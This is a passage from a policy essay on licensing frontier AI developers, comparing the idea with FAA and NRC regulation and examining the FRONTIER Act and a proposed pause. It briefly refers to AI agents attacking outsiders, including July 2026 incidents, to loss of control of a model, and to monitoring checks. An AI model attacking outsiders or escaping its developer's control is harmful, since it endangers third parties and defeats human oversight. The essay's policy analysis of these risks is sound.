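A pause is harder to defend on this point because, under the Sanders and Casar bill, established companies could presumably go on selling their existing models, while a newcomer couldn't train a competitor until the department was ready. The FAA was two and a half years late with its safety management rule, and a president who disliked the AI law could leave the department understaffed for longer than that.

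### The nuclear slowdown

American utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and after 1978 they ordered no more for about thirty years. Critics blame the NRC, and they have a point about its incentives, since the public blames a regulator for accidents but seldom for plants that were never built. Coal supplied much of the electricity instead, and its pollution has killed far more Americans than nuclear power has.

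Licensing wasn't the only reason utilities cancelled nuclear plants. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, interest rates were high, and some owners managed their projects badly. Cancellations had also begun before the accident at Three Mile Island. Nobody can say with confidence how many more plants would have been completed under a faster regulator.

The objection that licensing causes delay is strongest against approving every model. Executive Order 14300 gives the NRC up to 18 months to decide on a new reactor, and a frontier model may be obsolete long before that. A company license that the developer amends when it wants to do something new would cause less delay, if the agency had to decide on each amendment by a deadline.

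The FRONTIER Act addresses the incentive problem by having verifiers ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could permit some alarming risks. For example, a model with $500 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $100 billion. Nuclear law doesn't allow that tradeoff, because the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires. A better rule would set a limit on risk first and weigh benefits only for models that fall under it.

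### Whether a regulator could know enough

Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the government's shortage of technical expertise as a reason to concentrate on a few large companies. The shortage is partly due to pay, since salaries on the main federal scale stop just below $200,000 and a good AI researcher can earn several times that.

Money could solve this, and Congress has already let some financial regulators set their own pay. A staff of 400, costing $500,000 a year each including overhead, would need $200 million a year. If five developers each spent $10 billion over three years, the minimum for a "very large" company in the FRONTIER Act, a fee of about 1.2 percent of their spending would cover it.

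Time is the tighter limit. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a verifier starting a year after Commerce licenses the first one that has room for a client. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, Commerce wrote its rules on time and the first license followed six months later, those developers wouldn't need a verifier until mid-2029. If no organization qualified, the requirement would never take effect. The bill does require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers.

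An agency could start sooner with checks that require little knowledge of machine learning, such as whether a test network is closed or whether each change to the monitors was approved by someone other than the person who made it. These checks would still be of some use without an agreed standard for a safe model, though the lack of one would limit the agency's work.

### Political use of the power

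A president could use a licensing agency to reward friendly companies and punish critics. The agency could harm a company just by leaving its application unanswered. The Fable 5 episode showed that the government can already block a model without publishing criteria, so the choice is partly about whether rules should govern that power.

The FRONTIER Act shows how such rules might look, although it covers only emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a final order would need written reasons and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. The government might get around this limit by giving a different reason, such as trade policy.

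The proposal would give developers weaker appeal rights than airlines have. A developer could ask for a hearing on a provisional order, but the Secretary who issued the order would also decide the appeal, and could take up to 30 days. Until the order became final, courts could hear only constitutional claims. A model could therefore be off the market for up to 45 days without the independent ruling that an airline can get within about a week.

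Legal independence also does not guarantee much. President Trump dismissed NTSB member Alvin Brown in May 2025 and NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June. An AI license would need protections that still work when the president controls the agency: a published list of grounds for refusal, approval by default for routine requests that the agency doesn't answer, and quick access to a court. This objection is the hardest to answer because each protection also makes it harder to stop a company that really is dangerous.

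### Developers the license can't reach

A U.S. licensing system could cover foreign companies that sell AI in the United States. Foreign airlines already need FAA operations specifications to fly there, and the European Union applies its AI rules to American companies. The license could also require American developers to get an amendment before publishing a model's weights.

An American agency can do little to a foreign company that publishes model weights abroad, and anyone can download those weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced the approach behind OpenAI's o1 in only about four months. Strict American rules might also push customers toward foreign models that have been through no checks.

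How much foreign competition weakens the case for licensing depends on the hazard. Restricting an American model's help with biological weapons delays that help only for the months until a foreign model can provide it, though defenders could use that time. A license would work much better against theft of an American company's weights, or attacks by its agents on outsiders, because foreign competitors don't affect those risks. Foreign competition is therefore a strong objection to a long pause but a weak one to rules on security and monitoring.

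Roll Call reports that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, and Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### Rules written before the accidents

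Many airline rules were written in response to fatal crashes. The ValuJet crash led to required fire suppression in cargo holds, and the Colgan Air crash led to compulsory safety management systems. A regulator of AI developers can't rely on writing rules after accidents, because an AI developer could cause a disaster so large that it would be too late to learn from it.

But in both industries, licensing began before the accidents. Congress required federal licenses for pilots and aircraft in commercial aviation in 1926, when American airlines were only beginning to carry passengers. In 1954 it required licenses for civilian reactors, before the country had a commercial nuclear plant. The 18 quality criteria came out nine years before Three Mile Island. Regulators began by requiring permission and setting fairly general rules, then added detail as they learned.

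Nuclear regulators had an advantage, because physicists already understood what radiation does and how a reactor could release it. AI researchers don't have comparable knowledge of how a model might cause a catastrophe. An AI agency would need to learn from near misses, but the state laws mostly leave these out of their definitions of a reportable incident. The FRONTIER Act's definition is wider, since it includes loss of control of a model even if no one was hurt. The July 2026 attacks on outsiders would probably have counted, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

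Reports would still miss any failure that gave no warning, which is another reason to limit what models can access before anyone has seen them misbehave.
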